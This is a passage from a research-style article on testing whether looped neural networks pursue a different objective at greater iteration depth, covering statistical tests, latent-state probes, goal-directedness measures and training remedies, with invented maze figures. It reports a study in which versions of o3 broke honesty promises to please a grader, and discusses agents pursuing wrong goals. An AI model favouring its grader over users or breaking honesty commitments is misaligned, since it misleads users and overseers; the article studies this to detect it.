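$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

For 26 switches one way and 3 the other, p is about 0.000015. The size of the change also needs an error estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the difference for each question and then the standard error of these differences. For the 80 trials, this method gives a fall of 29 points, with an interval of 17 to 40.

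Few trials may switch even in a large test. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, the median comparison had 18 items whose result changed, and 20 of 114 comparisons had fewer than 10. The exact formula remains valid for such small numbers, but p cannot fall below 0.05 unless at least six trials switch. If exactly six switch, they must all switch in the same direction.

In the 110 harder trials, the network reached no target at 5 iterations, so the laboratory can instead compare each answer at 50 iterations with the answer at the first depth that reached a target. If the first target was usually A and the target at 50 iterations was usually B, these trials are also evidence of a shift.

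Two other mistakes could make the evidence look stronger than it is. One is treating 20 mazes run ten times each as 200 independent trials. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times larger on real language-model tests. The other is comparing all 45 pairs of ten depths without correcting for the chance that some will differ by luck. Chandrahas's library corrects for this with Holm's method, which would require the smallest of the 45 p-values to be below about 0.0011. It is easier to choose the two main depths in advance.

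### A changed objective or a better plan

Even if the network switches from A to B in many trials, its objective may be the same. A network that looks for the shortest route to either target would switch if it found a short route to B that it had missed at 5 iterations. Matching the route lengths is meant to exclude this, but the match may be poor.

Varying the costs is a stronger test. Let c be the number of extra steps needed to reach B instead of A, and v the number of extra steps at which the network is equally likely to choose either. A simple model of the choice is

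$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (v - c)}}$$

β measures how closely the choice follows the costs and the preference. Greater competence can raise β, while a change in the network's preference changes v. The next table gives B's share at several costs in the invented example.

| Run | B 4 steps shorter | Equal | B 4 steps longer | B 8 steps longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 iterations | 93% | 79% | 50% | 21% |
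| 5 iterations, if choices follow cost | 79% | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| 5 iterations, if choices are random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At 50 iterations, the network accepts up to four extra steps to reach B. If it already chooses the nearer target at 5 iterations, it values the two targets equally at that point, and the preference for B is new. If its choices at 5 iterations are random, they don't show whether it has a preference. It may have favoured B from the start but needed more iterations to act on it. Trials where the targets are equally far away can't distinguish these explanations, because in both cases the network would choose B 50% of the time at 5 iterations.

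The laboratory can also give the short run the answer that the long run found. In a network that stores a draft answer separately, such as the Tiny Recursive Model, the laboratory could insert the route to B as the first draft and run 5 iterations. If the network keeps this route when it is better by the old objective and rejects it when it is worse, the short run probably lacked only the plan. If the network can follow the route but keeps returning to A, the long run more likely pursued a different objective.

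This test needs a control, because some networks keep any draft they are given. The laboratory should also insert poor routes and routes to a useless target, which the network ought to reject. It should insert only the answer, since the full latent state from the long run might also contain the new preference.

### Checks on the latent state

Behavioural tests can show that a preference changed without showing whether the latent state stores it or the weights rebuild it at every iteration.

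The block does not receive the iteration count, so a preference that appears only late must depend on something in the latent state. Researchers can test this by taking the state from a 50-iteration run that reached B, starting a new maze from it, and running 5 iterations. They can then repeat the test with a state from a run that reached A. If the network favours B only when it starts from the B state, the state carries the preference. If both states lead to the same target, the weights and the new maze probably determine the target.

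A transplanted state can also contain a partial solution to the old maze, which might lead towards B by accident. Varying the positions of the targets helps rule this out. The check can miss unusual states that would change the target, so Anil and colleagues' search for harmful starting states would be a stricter test. A network that always returns to the same wrong target would pass the check and also get a perfect path-independence score.

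**Probing for the goal at each depth.** A probe should predict which target the network will reach, not where the targets are, because both positions are already in the input. As a control, researchers can train the same probe on the input alone, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board. They should also train a new probe at every depth, because the network may store the same information differently after more iterations.

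Probe results are easy to misread, as Arghal and colleagues' experiments show. Before their agent reasoned in text, a small neural network used as a probe could identify the contents of the grid's squares from the agent's internal state with about 75% accuracy. After the reasoning, accuracy was only 60%, and the goal's location was also harder to read. But the next move had become easier to predict, so the agent hadn't necessarily lost its goal. Reasoning may have replaced its representation of the grid with the decision based on it. Accuracy also depended on the type of probe, with a linear probe reaching 39% on 11 × 11 grids and the small neural network 76%.

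Probes can also reveal a mistaken belief. On average across the grid sizes tested, about 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the map decoded from its internal state. A maze network that goes to B at 50 iterations might likewise have represented A in the wrong place. If so, the extra iterations changed its belief about where A is, possibly without changing its objective.

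**Altering the goal and watching later iterations.** Suppose that a probe finds a direction in the latent state that distinguishes runs heading for A from runs heading for B. Researchers can reverse it at iteration 25 and continue to 50:

| What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The representation and the behaviour both stay reversed | the altered part of the state holds the goal |
| Later iterations restore both | the weights, the input or another part of the state rebuild the goal |
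| The representation stays reversed but the behaviour does not change | the network does not rely on this representation |

This test is most informative when repeated at several depths. If the network restores goal A after a change at iteration 5 but goal B after a change at iteration 45, the process that maintains the goal must have changed with depth.

A random change of the same size is an essential control, since any large disturbance might alter the output. Azizi and colleagues included this control when they tested their refusal direction on an Ouro model running at one loop. Adding the direction raised the refusal gap from −0.17 to 0.22.

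Failing to change the behaviour is much weaker evidence than changing it. Arghal and colleagues replaced internal states with states from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced the states in all layers at once, and only at certain words. Someone who altered only one layer might wrongly conclude that the network had no internal goal. Restoring a goal also doesn't show that it is the intended one.

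### Measures of goal-directedness at each depth

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities for a given goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), models build towers from blocks whose heights they can measure only roughly. A separate task tests how well each model estimates a height when it has nothing else to do. From such subtasks, the researchers calculate the score a model would get if it used its full abilities. Applied at depth k, their measure becomes

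$$GD_k = \frac{R_k - R_{\text{random}}}{R_k^{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

R_k is the actual score at that depth, and R_k^capable is the score calculated from the subtasks. Suppose random behaviour earns 10 points. At 5 iterations, the network earns 30 out of a possible 50, and at 50 iterations it earns 50 out of a possible 90. Its goal-directedness is 0.5 at both depths, although its score has risen.

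A laboratory would calculate directedness separately for A and B, testing each target alone at every depth to measure the network's capability. If directedness fell towards A and rose towards B while the network could still reach A as well as before, that would be evidence of a change of objective. The method needs tasks that divide into clear subtasks, and it assumes that a model makes a full effort on the short ones. Language models measured each block fewer times when estimating heights was part of a larger task, which supports this assumption.

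Another approach is to measure how well an objective predicts behaviour at any level of competence. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, predict that an agent with objective U will choose option d with a probability proportional to exp(βU(d)). For one choice among n options, their score is

$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\beta(d) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

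The average is over the agent's actual choices. Because β can take any value, an agent that makes mistakes can still count as pursuing U. In the paper's example, a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it. A mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The next table applies this to the invented maze results, treating A, B and neither as three options. A minus sign means the network achieves the objective less often than a random choice among the three would.

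| Result | Reach A | Reach B | Reach either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 iterations | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| 50: more competence | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 50: shift in preference | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50: breakdown | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.46 |

"Reach either" best explains the result with more competence, and "reach B" best explains the shift. The scores need signs because the original measure also gives reliable avoidance a high score. Without signs, breakdown would have the highest score in the table. A real test should score the network's individual moves, because failing to reach a target is not an option in the same sense as a move.

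MacDermott and colleagues warn that two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if an early choice takes them to different places, so a laboratory should compare depths on the same set of positions. The score also depends on the candidate objectives, because any agent looks perfectly directed towards the objective of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is another form of the bottle-cap problem.

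For looped language models, a laboratory could adapt a method from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to know whether a model follows the preferences of its users or those of the grader, the program that scores its answers in training. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use the first style, the preference for the grader is

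$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a rate is already close to 0 or 1. Højmark and colleagues compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. In one test, the model could break a promise of honesty to complete a task. An early version broke the promise in 40% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. By the formula, the preference for the grader rose from about 0.7 to 4.2.

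The same comparison could use loop counts instead of stages of training. Experimenters would need to run both copies at every loop count and check that each can still recall the grader's invented preferences. Otherwise a two-loop model might seem unaffected by those preferences only because it can't recall them.

Højmark and colleagues also validated their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and a depth test should be validated in a similar way. A laboratory could train one network to reach A at every depth and another to reach A at 5 iterations and B at 50. If the test can't distinguish these two networks, its results for other networks are little evidence of whether extra iterations changed the objective.

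*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and probes depend on how researchers interpret internal states. This is a serious objection to any single score meant to reveal a network's true goal. It is weaker against a comparison between different numbers of iterations, because the assumptions and test cases stay the same. But the choice of candidate objectives can still determine whether the change looks like a new objective or a better plan for an old one.

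### Training for the same objective at every depth

Training at randomly chosen depths is the most direct way to reduce depth dependence. A network trained this way should pass the matched-cost test both at depths skipped in training and at depths beyond the training maximum. Its competence may still rise with depth, but the number of extra steps it will take to reach one target should not. For a language model, the refusal gap should remain large at every loop count.

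Starting some training runs from random latent states, as Anil and colleagues did, should make the outcome depend less on the starting state. A network trained this way should choose the same target whether it receives a state from a run that reached A or one that reached B, and even when it starts from the worst states an optimizer can find. Such networks may become path independent only after many iterations, so the laboratory also has to repeat the test with few iterations.

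Neither method helps if the training cases don't distinguish the intended objective from the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can then end with an agent that pursues the wrong objective. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fraction α of the training levels distinguishes the two objectives, and training stops within ε of the best average reward. An agent that pursues the wrong objective everywhere loses at most α in average reward, so training can end with that agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

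An alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. A second program looks for levels where this difference is large. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. In theory, an agent within ε of the best worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best reward in any mixture of the available levels. The practical versions were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. They also need the reward to be correct in the unusual levels.

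For a looped network, the second program could choose the number of iterations as well as the level. It would have to measure regret against the best result achievable with that many iterations. Otherwise, it would keep choosing one iteration, at which even a well-trained network may fail. The trained network should then succeed on new conflict cases at iteration counts the program rarely chose.

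Designers can also make the latent state settle by using a contraction or penalizing late movement. This should stop the answer from changing during very long runs, but a network can settle on B as firmly as on A. So the network would still have to pass the conflict cases at the depth where it settles, and favour the same target at the shallower depths where people might stop it to save computation.
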